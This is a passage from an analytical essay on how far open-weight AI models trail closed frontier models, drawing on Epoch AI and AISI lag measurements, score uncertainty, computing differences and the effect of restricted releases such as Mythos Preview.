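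Companies can respond to news faster by changing a model they already have than by training a new one. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second AISI exercise that no model had finished before, and AISI notes that such jumps don't always require a new model. A competitor's launch can also change when a company announces finished work. OpenAI could have hurried the release of GPT-5.5, as Hughes hurried its laser announcement, but that would hardly have changed what the model could do.

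### How far behind the followers are

Most current measurements of lag compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The lag is usually the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
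| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The figures from October 2025 and from September and October 2026 are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and both AISI figures are from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's October 2026 figure for cyber is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their figures does not show that the gap has widened again.

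How far a model lags depends on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched models four months older on AISI's short tasks. On the longer attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind on a general index of intelligence. Gaps on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, have been almost twice as large as those on public benchmarks.

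Small errors in a score can also change a lag by months. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, 151.6 points on its general index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The lower end would put the model more than eight months behind, and the upper end would put it about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. The true uncertainty in the lag is smaller, because much of the error probably affects every model's score in the same direction.

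These lags are also backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from forward-looking lags, which measure how long the follower will need to reach today's best model. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. AISI warns that its results do not predict when open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

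### What a steady lag can hide

None of these numbers measures how much the leaders' releases accelerate other developers. Suppose the best closed models gain 15 points a year on an index and the best open ones stay four months behind them. If the open developers would have gained 15 points a year without the releases, the releases have not accelerated them. If they would have gained only 10, then after two years they are 10 points ahead of where they would have been, or a year's progress at that slower pace. The measured lag is four months in both cases.

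The lag also measures only the closest follower. If twenty companies are trying to catch up, the best may be four months behind and most a year or more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The average doesn't show this variation, and which company is closest at any moment depends partly on which has just released a model.

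Differences in computing power are weak evidence that followers gain something from the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together. If the leaders' computing grows fourfold a year, a company with a tenth as much computing is about 20 months behind (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years). Yet the best open models were only 4 to 7 months behind. Borrowed ideas, distillation or the followers' own efficiency could explain the difference.

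Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas account for most of it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for training their final models, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply rebuild what the leaders had shown. Ideas also go both ways, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read what open developers publish. But some of those experiments may be attempts to find out how a leader achieved its result, as Baek's were.

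Developers' comments provide mixed evidence. Baidu had been committed to keeping its models closed, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a motive. DeepSeek's release thus changed how Baidu distributed its work, which is different from helping Baidu build it. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", in remarks quoted by Epoch AI. If he is right, a steady flow of public demonstrations from the United States has not been enough to offset the leaders' advantage in chips.

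Restricted releases may eventually provide a better test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most rivals learned what it could do without being able to use it. If open models take much longer to match it than they took to match models on general sale, access would seem to matter more than knowing what a model can do. In October 2026 the best open model on Epoch's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which reached its level six or seven months after closed models did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 as a model already in use on 21 August, so closed models had reached that level by February, before Mythos Preview.

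Six months after Mythos Preview, no open model had caught up with it on this index. The usual lag in cyber tasks is at least that long, so this doesn't yet count as evidence that restricting access worked. The comparison is also muddied because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in the same month. Rivals could therefore pay for access to a model of roughly that ability and learn from it, although OpenAI's safeguards may have blocked some of its capabilities.
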